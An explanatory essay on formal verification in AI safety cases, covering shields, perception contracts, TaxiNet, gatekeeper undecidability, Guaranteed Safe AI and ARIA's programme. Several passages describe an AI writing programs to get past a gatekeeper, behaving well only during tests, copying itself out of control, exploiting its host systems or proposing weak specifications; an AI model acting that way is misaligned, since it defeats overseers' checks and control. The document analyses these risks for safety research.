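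No safety violations occurred on any track. Bohrer and colleagues conclude that the formal guarantees apply most of the time, which is true of the two slower tracks. On the fast one, the physics did not meet the model's assumptions in two thirds of the checks, so the lack of violations there is mostly evidence from simulation. The proof also assumes perfect sensors and a plan with safe waypoints, so the robot would still follow a plan that leads through a parked truck.

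### Shields for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, so it will sometimes try dangerous actions. A shield removes unsafe actions from the agent's choices before it acts, both during and after training.

We can compute a shield by working backwards from the accidents. Suppose the tug moves along a row of squares towards a truck. At each step it raises its speed by one, lowers it by one or keeps it the same, then moves that many squares. It crashes if it reaches the truck's square. If the truck is 1 square away and the speed is 2, the tug crashes even if it slows down, because it still moves 1 square. We mark this state as unsafe. At 3 squares and speed 3, slowing down leads to that unsafe state and the other two actions cause a crash, so we mark this state too. We continue until there are no more states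 to mark. The shield then blocks every action that could lead to a marked state. At 5 squares and speed 2 it blocks only speeding up, so the agent can still slow down or keep its speed.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) introduced an algorithm that generates shields from rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must never happen or must eventually happen. In its experiments, shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones, and most learned better. The main drawback is that somebody must supply a model of which actions are unsafe in which situations.

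That model is often uncertain. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) allows a range for each probability, such as "the tug skids in 1% to 3% of hard stops". A policy, meaning a way of choosing actions, counts as safe if it obeys the rule with a required probability even in the worst case within those ranges. The paper proves that its shield admits every safe policy and no unsafe one. The theorem assumes that the ranges contain the true probabilities, but if they are estimated from samples, that assumption holds only with a stated level of confidence.

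### When the monitor depends on a neural network

So far the monitor has received its distances from a reliable laser scanner. If the tug has only a camera, the distances come from the neural network, and neither the monitor nor the verified brake controller can protect the tug from the network's mistakes.

A perception contract is a way of stating how wrong the network may be. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) defines a contract as a map M that gives, for each true state x of the system, a set M(x) of outputs. It has to do two things:

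- For every relevant state and environment, the network's output must be in M(x).
- The whole system must stay safe for every output in M(x).

For the tug, the contract could be that the estimate never exceeds the true distance by more than 1 metre. The team can prove, without reasoning about pixels, that a tug which brakes at any estimate of 8 metres or less is safe if the contract holds. To check whether the network meets the contract, the team compares its estimates with measured distances. This is ordinary testing and gives only statistical confidence.

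*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) analyses an aircraft landing by camera and a drone flying through gates. The paper's algorithm refines the contract using both the data and the safety requirement, and identifies the conditions under which the aircraft can land safely. It can also find conditions that might make the system unsafe, such as a low sun. The tug's team could then restrict the operating domain or add a sensor that works in glare.

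During operation, the tug has to calculate from an estimate how far away the obstacle could really be. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) describes a map from each perceived value to a possible error, which the controller can allow for. This map is also learned from data, so it can be wrong in conditions that the data don't include.

### TaxiNet

A contract doesn't help much if the network often makes large errors, but engineers can then work with the probabilities of those errors. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does this for TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate how far the aircraft is from the line and which way it is heading. The system fails if the aircraft strays more than 8 metres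 from the line or turns more than 35 degrees away from it.

The researchers replaced the camera and the network with a table of probabilities. They grouped positions into five bands and headings into three, then counted the network's answers on 11,108 images with known positions. The results for the heading were:

| True heading | Network reports straight | Network reports left | Network reports right |
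|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

They combined these figures with simple models of the controller and the aircraft. PRISM, a tool for analysing probabilistic systems, then took less than 0.1 seconds to calculate the probability of failure over up to 30 steps.

We can follow the first two steps by hand. The aircraft starts on the line, heading straight. Because the network often outputs "left" for a straight heading, the controller turns right with a probability of about 26.6%. The aircraft is now right of the line and heading right. The network may then output "on the line" (33.9%) and "heading left" (10.7%), and the controller turns right again, past the permitted angle. Including rarer combinations of outputs, the probability of this second mistake is about 3.7%. The probability of failing this way within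 two decisions is therefore 0.266 × 0.037, or about 1%. That is far too high for a real aircraft, but developers can use the calculation to see which error to fix first.

The researchers also added a runtime guard that checks for patterns of neuron activity associated with large errors. If an image fails the check, the system takes another, and after several failures in a row the system stops. The guard accepted 82.1% of the images. The network's heading accuracy was 76% on those images, compared with 70% on all images, and the calculated probability of failure fell.

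A proof assistant could check the mathematical step from the table to the probability of failure, but the table's entries are statistical estimates. For example, the network never reported "right" for the 2,101 images with the aircraft heading left, so the model gives this error zero probability. With so few images, the true rate could be as high as about 0.14%. Păsăreanu and colleagues allowed for limited data by calculating confidence intervals for the final result, but this took much longer, and they couldn't get beyond four steps in two hours.

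More images would narrow those intervals, but the analysis also assumes that the images are representative and that conditions don't change. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) gives separate counts for TaxiNet in bright and dark conditions. For an aircraft on the line and heading straight, the network was right on 964 bright images and gave one particular wrong heading on 44. On dark images it was right on 499 and gave that same wrong heading on 621, so a table based on bright images would be badly wrong in the dark.

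The model also treats each error as independent of the last. If the tug's network missed a truck in one of every 10 images and the misses were independent, it would miss the truck five times in a row only once in 100,000 approaches. But if glare causes the misses, the network may miss the truck in every image until the collision. A safety case that uses this method needs evidence about runs of consecutive errors as well as the average error rate.

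### What undecidability rules out

People sometimes argue that Rice's theorem makes it impossible to prove AI systems safe. The theorem applies to any property of programs' behavior that some programs have and others lack, such as never deleting a file. It states that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether the program has that property.

The theorem allows a proof about one particular program, like the one the seL4 researchers produced, and an algorithm that sometimes answers "don't know". It doesn't apply to checking whether the tug's network satisfies a given formula, because the network does a fixed number of calculations on a finite set of possible images. An exact check is therefore possible in principle, though it may be far too slow.

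In November, *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) proved a related result about a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides which may run. Every approval must come with a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a machine can check. If the rule is "never perform the forbidden action", every unsafe program has a certificate showing that it is unsafe, namely the step at which it breaks the rule. But no finite rulebook can certify every safe program as safe without also certifying some unsafe ones.

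The proof uses programs that run another computation and perform the forbidden action only if it finishes. Such a program is safe exactly when the computation runs forever. A complete rulebook would therefore provide a certificate for every computation that runs forever, but Alan Turing's work on the halting problem shows that this is impossible. Pérez-Acle's example is a program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. To certify this program, the gatekeeper would have to prove Goldbach's conjecture.

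Two other rules are that a program's output must not reveal a secret and that every request must eventually get an answer. For these, no rulebook can certify every violation either. A time limit makes all these questions decidable, but for some programs, a checker that is always right needs about as long as running the program up to the limit.

Such programs seem rare unless somebody writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle tested 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Among the programs whose status could be settled, running each for 128 steps exposed all the unsafe ones. This result is less reassuring for untrusted code, because an AI system might write such a program to get past the gatekeeper.

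Both theorems are about gatekeepers that must accept every safe program. A gatekeeper that may reject some of them can avoid the problem. Let P be the set of safe programs and O the smaller set that the gatekeeper has to accept for the system to be useful. It needs only a set A that it can check, with

O ⊆ A ⊆ P.

The Linux kernel accepts small extensions, called eBPF programs, only if it can prove them safe. It rejects the rest, including some that are harmless.

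The tug's monitor has an even easier task, because it only has to check one inequality about the next 0.4 seconds, not predict everything the network will ever do. If the inequality fails, the tug brakes, even if the network was about to brake anyway.

This approach reduces performance, and a crude test can reduce it a lot. In one of Pérez-Acle's experiments, the gatekeeper accepted only systems in which the forbidden action appeared nowhere. It accepted 71.9% of the safe systems with three states but only 47.3% of those with five. The tug's team should therefore decide in advance what the monitor has to allow, for example driving at 5 m/s when nothing is within 15 metres. Even the strictest rule in the braking table allows that, since it requires only 11.3 metres.

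## Safety cases for general-purpose AI models

The tug's monitor can override the neural network because distances and speeds are enough to describe a collision. A general-purpose AI model, such as a language model that answers questions, writes programs and operates other software, can do harm in far more ways. For most of them, nobody has an equivalent of the braking rule. Some claims in a safety case for such a model could still be supported by proofs.

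### Which claims could rest on proof

Suppose an airport buys an AI agent, a language model that can use other programs to carry out tasks. The agent plans routes for the tugs, writes updates for the airport's software and answers questions from staff. Its safety case might contain these claims:

| Claim | What a theorem could be about | What the proof would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can reach the internet only through a gateway that logs every message | The operating system, the gateway and the network settings | Hardware faults, and harm done by messages the gateway allows |
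| The server that runs the model never reveals one customer's data to another | The serving software | Leaks through timing |
| No route plan lets two tugs enter the same junction at once | A model of the apron and its traffic | Whether real tugs and people behave as the model predicts |
| The agent never gives staff harmful advice | No accepted specification | Everything |
| The agent does not deceive the people who supervise it | No accepted specification | Everything |

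Engineers could in principle prove the claims about the gateway and the server, because those claims concern ordinary software and hardware. Just as seL4's theorems hold for any user program, these proofs could hold whatever the language model does, so nobody would have to understand the model.

The claim about junctions can be proved relative to a model of the apron. Nobody has to verify the agent here either, because a small program can check each plan before any tug moves. Suppose tugs drive at 3 to 4 m/s and take up to 5 seconds to clear a junction. Tug A starts 60 metres away, so it arrives after 15 to 20 seconds and is clear by 25. Tug B sets off at the same time from 120 metres away and arrives after 30 seconds at the earliest, so the checker can prove that the tugs never occupy the junction together.

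But if tug A waits 10 seconds for a pedestrian, it may still be in the junction when tug B arrives. The theorem is true of a model that leaves out pedestrians. A more cautious model allows each tug a delay of up to 10 seconds, so tug A might not clear the junction until 35 seconds. The checker then rejects the plan unless tug B starts more than 5 seconds later.

Advice and deception are harder because nobody has yet written a specification for them. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* distinguishes the properties people want from the specification, the implementation and reality, and describes a substantial gap between each level and the next. Engineers can get from property to specification fairly easily for the gateway, where most of their work comes later, but they have not yet managed it for harmful advice.

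A team can sometimes replace a claim that has no specification with a narrower claim that has one. For example, it could replace "the agent does not help anyone attack a computer network" with "programs started by the agent cannot open a network connection", which could become a theorem. The narrower claim is weaker, because the agent could still write instructions for a person to carry out an attack.

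### The software around the model

Researchers have begun work on proofs about the software that runs language models. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, a project with collaborators at Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL that aims to build inference-serving software with machine-checked guarantees of correctness. Inference-serving software runs a trained model to answer users' requests, and companies and governments now depend on it every day. An attacker who could crash it, or break the isolation between customers whose requests share a graphics processor, could do a lot of damage.

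The isolation claim resembles seL4's confidentiality theorem. Let s and t be two states of the server that differ only in customer p's prompts. Customer q should get the same reply in both:

if s ~q t, then reply(q, s) = reply(q, t).

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the requirement has to compare the two states with the same random numbers. The requirement may also be too strict for an ordinary server, because servers often process several customers' requests together, which can slightly change the rounding. A different prompt from p could then change a word in q's reply without revealing anything useful. The engineers would have to fix the order of the calculations or prove a weaker property.

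The requirement also doesn't cover timing. Some servers store the calculations for the opening words of a recent prompt so they can reuse them. If q sends the same opening and gets an unusually fast reply, q can guess that someone else has just used it. A proof that leaves out timing would not rule out this leak, just as the seL4 proofs do not rule out cache leaks.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. One reason it gives is that people cannot fully monitor AI agents, which may try to exploit weaknesses in the systems they run on. The agenda claims that securing only the parts people can formally define would still leave an agent with far fewer ways to attack. According to Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026), researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, examined in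 June whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure on which AI runs.

The same methods can protect systems that an AI might attack. *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* notes that secure infrastructure is worth having even without the threat from AI. But if a future model copied itself out of its developer's control, a well-protected power grid might make it harder for the model to seize power. This could justify protection that would be too expensive against ordinary attackers alone.

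Proofs about infrastructure don't restrict what an agent does through the channels it is allowed to use. If the airport's agent is allowed to send email, it can send a persuasive lie. Software the agent writes can also meet its specification and still harm other systems. For example, a program might send a series of valid requests to a database elsewhere on the internet and trigger a bug nobody knows about. To rule this out, the specification would have to describe every system the program might contact.

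### The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed going further and proving things about an AI system's effects on the world. A guaranteed safe system, as they define it, has three components besides the AI itself:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
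- A verifier produces a certificate that the AI satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

For the airport's agent, the world model could describe how tugs and people move. The specification could limit the probability of a collision to one in a million per shift, and the verifier could check each plan against that limit. A certificate can establish an upper limit on the probability of an accident without showing that an accident is impossible.

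Each component can be more or less rigorous, and Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The table lists some of these options.

| Component | Weaker options | Stronger options |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Causal models that experts have fully audited, or models proved consistent with the laws of physics |
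| Specification | Human judges' intuitions, or English rules that an AI system interprets | Formal rules for limited properties, or for comprehensive ones |
| Verifier | Ad hoc tests, or automated searches for failures | A sound limit on the probability of failure, or a proof short enough for people to read |

Their argument for the whole approach has roughly these steps:

1. Testing alone cannot show that a powerful AI system is safe enough.
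2. People can build a world model that covers every effect relevant to safety and is cautious where they are unsure.
3. People can write a specification that rules out the unacceptable effects.
4. A verifier can show that the AI system, or each of its outputs, satisfies the specification in the world model.
5. People can confirm that the certificate is about the system they are using.
6. Therefore they can know how safe the system is in the real world.

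For premise 1, Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day. A more capable system might also recognise a test and behave well only while the test lasts, in which case even a long record of good results would be weak evidence.

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, criticises the rest of the argument, as well as Tegmark and Omohundro's *Provably safe systems* (2023), which makes even bolder claims. One is that provably safe systems could counteract every risk in a long survey of possible AI catastrophes, including an attack in which terrorists use AI to design a virus and use drones to spread it.

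### Whether anyone can model enough of the world

The critic's main objection to premise 2 is that engineers have proofs about programs but not about physical outcomes. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool called PropCheck on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, which gave engineers a guarantee against faults in the program but no guarantee about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis cited in the essay attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. If verification removed all of the software risk, the failure rate would fall only from about 50% to 40%.

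The critic also thinks that the worst AI threats are too complicated to model. To predict whether a new virus would harm people, the critic argues, we would have to simulate the virus in a human body for years. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. Simulating a body would also require detailed measurements of one to start from, and after years of work a team at Google had mapped about a millionth of one human brain.

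A reader of the essay replied that this attacks a claim the proposers never made. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that "provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens". If L is a list of forbidden sequences, the specification could be:

for every order x, if the machine makes x, then x contains no sequence in L.

Proving this doesn't require simulating a human body. The reader's reply seems right, but the theorem covers only viruses on the list. A safety case would need a separate claim that the list contains everything dangerous, and the tug's list of hazards has the same problem. Dalrymple and colleagues also make a more ambitious proposal, in which the machine comes with a limit on the risk of harmful use for any sequence. The critic's objection to that proposal is much stronger.

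Omohundro answers that engineers should design systems that can be proved safe instead of trying to verify existing ones. He adds that physicists know the laws behind everyday events, and that each branch of engineering has good models of its materials and machines. This approach is plausible for a lock or a computer chip, but it helps much less with people, who weren't designed to be verified. Knowing the laws of physics also doesn't mean that anyone can calculate their consequences, and engineers mostly rely on measurements and large safety margins.

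Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the general worry about complexity in three ways. First, a world model can represent uncertainty, for example by including several things a person might do. Second, every other approach to safety also depends on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. Third, an AI system would have to plan very reliably to be a serious danger to humanity, which suggests that accurate enough models are possible.

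The last of these arguments is weak. An attacker has to predict the results of only one plan that works, whereas a guarantee has to cover every plan the AI might choose. And if the accurate model is a huge neural network inside the AI, people can't audit it.

Dalrymple and colleagues also give a formula for the remaining doubt. If the world model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least

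(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 1/10,000 and 1,000 steps, this is about 90%. Reaching 99% would require ε to be about 1/100,000, and the evidence for that has to come from observing the world.

A capable planner can also make ε much larger than past observations suggest. Suppose the model of the apron is wrong about one plan in 10,000, and each mistake makes a dangerous route look unusually fast. If an agent considers 10,000 plans, the model has about a 63% chance of being wrong about at least one, and an agent that prefers fast plans will tend to pick it. The checker approves the plan because it uses the same faulty model. The team therefore has to estimate ε from plans the agent chooses, not from typical ones.

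The definition of guaranteed safe AI allows a limit on the probability of failure. The critic's essay overstates the case on this one point, because it treats the proposal as a promise that complex systems will never fail and contrasts this with the estimates that structural engineers produce. Dalrymple and colleagues point to bridges, about a quarter of which collapsed within a decade in the 1870s, compared with fewer than 0.4% after engineers understood the theory better. Engineers achieved this without proving that any particular bridge would stand. The example supports using mathematical models for safety, but the proposal asks for more than engineers needed for bridges.

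### Whether anyone can specify harm

The proposers give one of the best examples of the difficulty with premise 3. Suppose we want a chatbot never to give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and what happens next, so the specification needs a very detailed world model. We could instead require the chatbot never to give advice it believes is harmful, but nobody has a reliable way to read a language model's beliefs. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

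The critic makes a similar point about misinformation. A rule against false statements and fake pictures would allow a real photograph published with the wrong date, which can still mislead people. The model's developers also can't know whether a user will post an answer online, put it in a speech or send it to one person, so it isn't clear whose beliefs the world model should include.

One remedy is to specify a proxy for harm that is easier to measure, such as whether an answer contains certain instructions. But an AI system optimizing hard for another goal may find answers that satisfy the specification and still do harm. For this reason, Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a specification for a capable planner may have to be very accurate.

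They suggest several approaches. A specification can use a neural network to define a concept that people find hard to formalise, though reviewers then have to check whether the network has learned the right concept. A specification can also be conservative and forbid more than necessary. Engineers can specify the whole system instead of its learned part, as the tug's team did with the tug's distance to obstacles. AI systems can also propose specifications, criticise them and find cases where two versions give different results.

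Dalrymple and colleagues add that most other approaches also need to formalise what an AI system should do. This is a fair reply to someone who prefers another approach, but it does not support premise 3, because the theorem about harmful advice is still missing even if everyone finds harm hard to define.

### Which forecasts about automated proving came true

Premise 4 looked very ambitious in 2024, when strong guarantees about even simple software took a lot of expert work. Dalrymple and colleagues hoped that AI would do most of this work. In the method they described, one model translates informal mathematics into formal statements and another tries to prove them. Both models then train on the successful proofs, so they improve together. The proposers thought a full solution might arrive "in the coming years", and Omohundro cited experts who expected that by 2026 AI would prove theorems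 as well as someone with a PhD.

AI has gone well beyond that forecast, as Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows. AI agents have also proved theorems about compiled code in open-source libraries and in Signal. Anthropic says formal verification used to be impractical for most software because it took years of expert effort.

Progress on translating people's intentions into logic has been slower, as shown by the unfaithful translations that Tolmach and Klaus describe. The critic had expected this pattern, accepting in the essay that AI would help with proofs but arguing that modelling and specification would remain the main obstacles.

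But the critic also predicted that AI wouldn't be a major help against serious AI threats until it was superintelligent, if ever. That now looks too pessimistic for cyberattacks, because fixing bugs and proving software secure directly reduce the threat. The prediction could still be right for engineered viruses, where the necessary biological models and data are missing.

In practice, general-purpose models such as Claude and Gemini write the proofs. The proposers had imagined a specialised system that knew only mathematics and computer science and could only send proofs to a checker, so it would have little ability to seek power. The checker still protects people from an invalid proof, unless the model finds a flaw in the checker like the one in Lean. It doesn't protect them if the model also writes the specification and makes it too weak.

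### Whether the proof is about this system

A mathematical proof is easy to share because anyone can check it. The critic disputes premise 5, arguing that a guarantee about a machine is harder to check. Suppose a DNA synthesiser comes with a proof that it cannot make smallpox. The buyer can check the proof on a computer but can't easily tell whether the machine's circuits match those in the theorem, or whether somebody has added a backdoor. The problem is worse for a chatbot on the internet, because the user never sees the computer that runs it. The critic concludes that such guarantees would need continuous physical inspections, and doubts that AI companies would agree to them.

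Tegmark and Omohundro answer this objection by proposing to build larger systems from simple, verified hardware that is guaranteed to reveal failure or tampering. Somebody would still have to inspect the first pieces, so the objection remains, but it is less serious than the essay suggests. A developer can identify a program's exact file with a cryptographic hash, and inspectors could check a sample of machines. A safety case already needs claims of this kind, such as that the tug runs a verified version of seL4.

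### How ARIA changed its programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on these ideas since mid-2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme, which runs until the end of 2027. Dalrymple worked at the agency when the proposal came out. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees in areas where mistakes are dangerous. ARIA hoped this would help persuade people to deploy powerful AI only behind a verified gatekeeper, which would check the AI's proposed actions before allowing them.

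In May 2026 the programme's director, Ammann, announced a new plan in *Safeguarded AI* and gave two reasons for it. AI had improved faster than ARIA expected, so the agency cancelled the part of the programme that would have fine-tuned its own models and moved the £18 million to tools. Countries had also become less likely to agree on gatekeepers in time. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

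ARIA wants the tools to let large numbers of AI agents work on proofs together. Agents would store programs, specifications and proofs in a shared database that accepts a theorem only after a checker has accepted its proof. Another strand of the work is a common mathematical language for systems that combine software, physical motion, chance and neural networks. One type of specification would limit how much an AI system may add to the risk of harm compared with doing nothing:

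P(harm if the AI acts) ≤ P(harm if it does nothing) + δ.

For the airport's agent, doing nothing could mean leaving the tugs parked. The formula is useful if "harm" means a collision, but for a chatbot, someone would still have to define harm.

Cybersecurity is the first application. Through the funding call that pays for Keystone, ARIA is asking teams to use AI to build critical software with machine-checked proofs of its main properties. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* quotes the call's premise that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". Ammann cites DARPA's helicopter trials as evidence that verified components can withstand determined attackers. ARIA hopes to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve, and it describes a Simplex design for some of these.

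The new plan addresses some of the critic's objections. Because the agents will produce more proofs than anyone can read, Ammann wants tools that help people find hidden assumptions and odd cases in the specifications. Ammann also accepts that a regulator needs good reason to believe a proof is about the system in question. Companies may want to keep their systems secret, so the agency is interested in certificates that outsiders can check without seeing private details.

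The programme also includes social questions, such as who decides how much risk is acceptable. A theorem can show that the probability of a blackout is below one in a million, but the people who would lose power should have a say in whether that is low enough.

Ammann leaves open how much the programme depends on well-behaved AI, and whether developers will still be able to steer the most advanced models through 2030. The slogan about speed and trust needs qualifying because, although people don't need to trust an AI system's proofs if a reliable checker accepts them, an uncooperative system could still refuse to look for a proof or suggest a subtly weak specification.

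### Proof in a safety case about cyberattacks

Barrett, Fox and Krook based their estimates of confidence on a safety case whose top claim is that an advanced AI model cannot give significant help with cyberattacks. No theorem expresses this claim, because "significant help" depends on what attackers already know and what they do with the model's answers.

Proof could add a little more support to the claim that the developer takes a dangerous function out of service within a week. The researchers' estimates for its three steps were 48% for detecting a new kind of attack, 81% for updating the safety case and 56% for taking the system offline, or about 22% overall. Engineers could prove that the servers stop running a function once an authorised person gives the order. Even if that made the last step certain, overall confidence would rise only to 0.48 × 0.81, or about 39%. The proof also wouldn't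 ensure that anyone gives the order.

If detection were certain, confidence would rise more, to 0.81 × 0.56, or about 45%. But this step concerns kinds of attack that nobody has specified, and a proof that a monitor detects every attack of a specified kind does not cover them.

Proofs may be more useful for the software that attackers would target. If a library is proven to have no memory errors, no AI model, however capable, can help anyone exploit one. The safety case would need a claim about how much damage attackers could do with the model's help, because the proof wouldn't show that the model gives no significant help. To support that claim, the developer would have to find out which likely targets run the verified software, how quickly the others will switch to it, and how else an attacker could get in.
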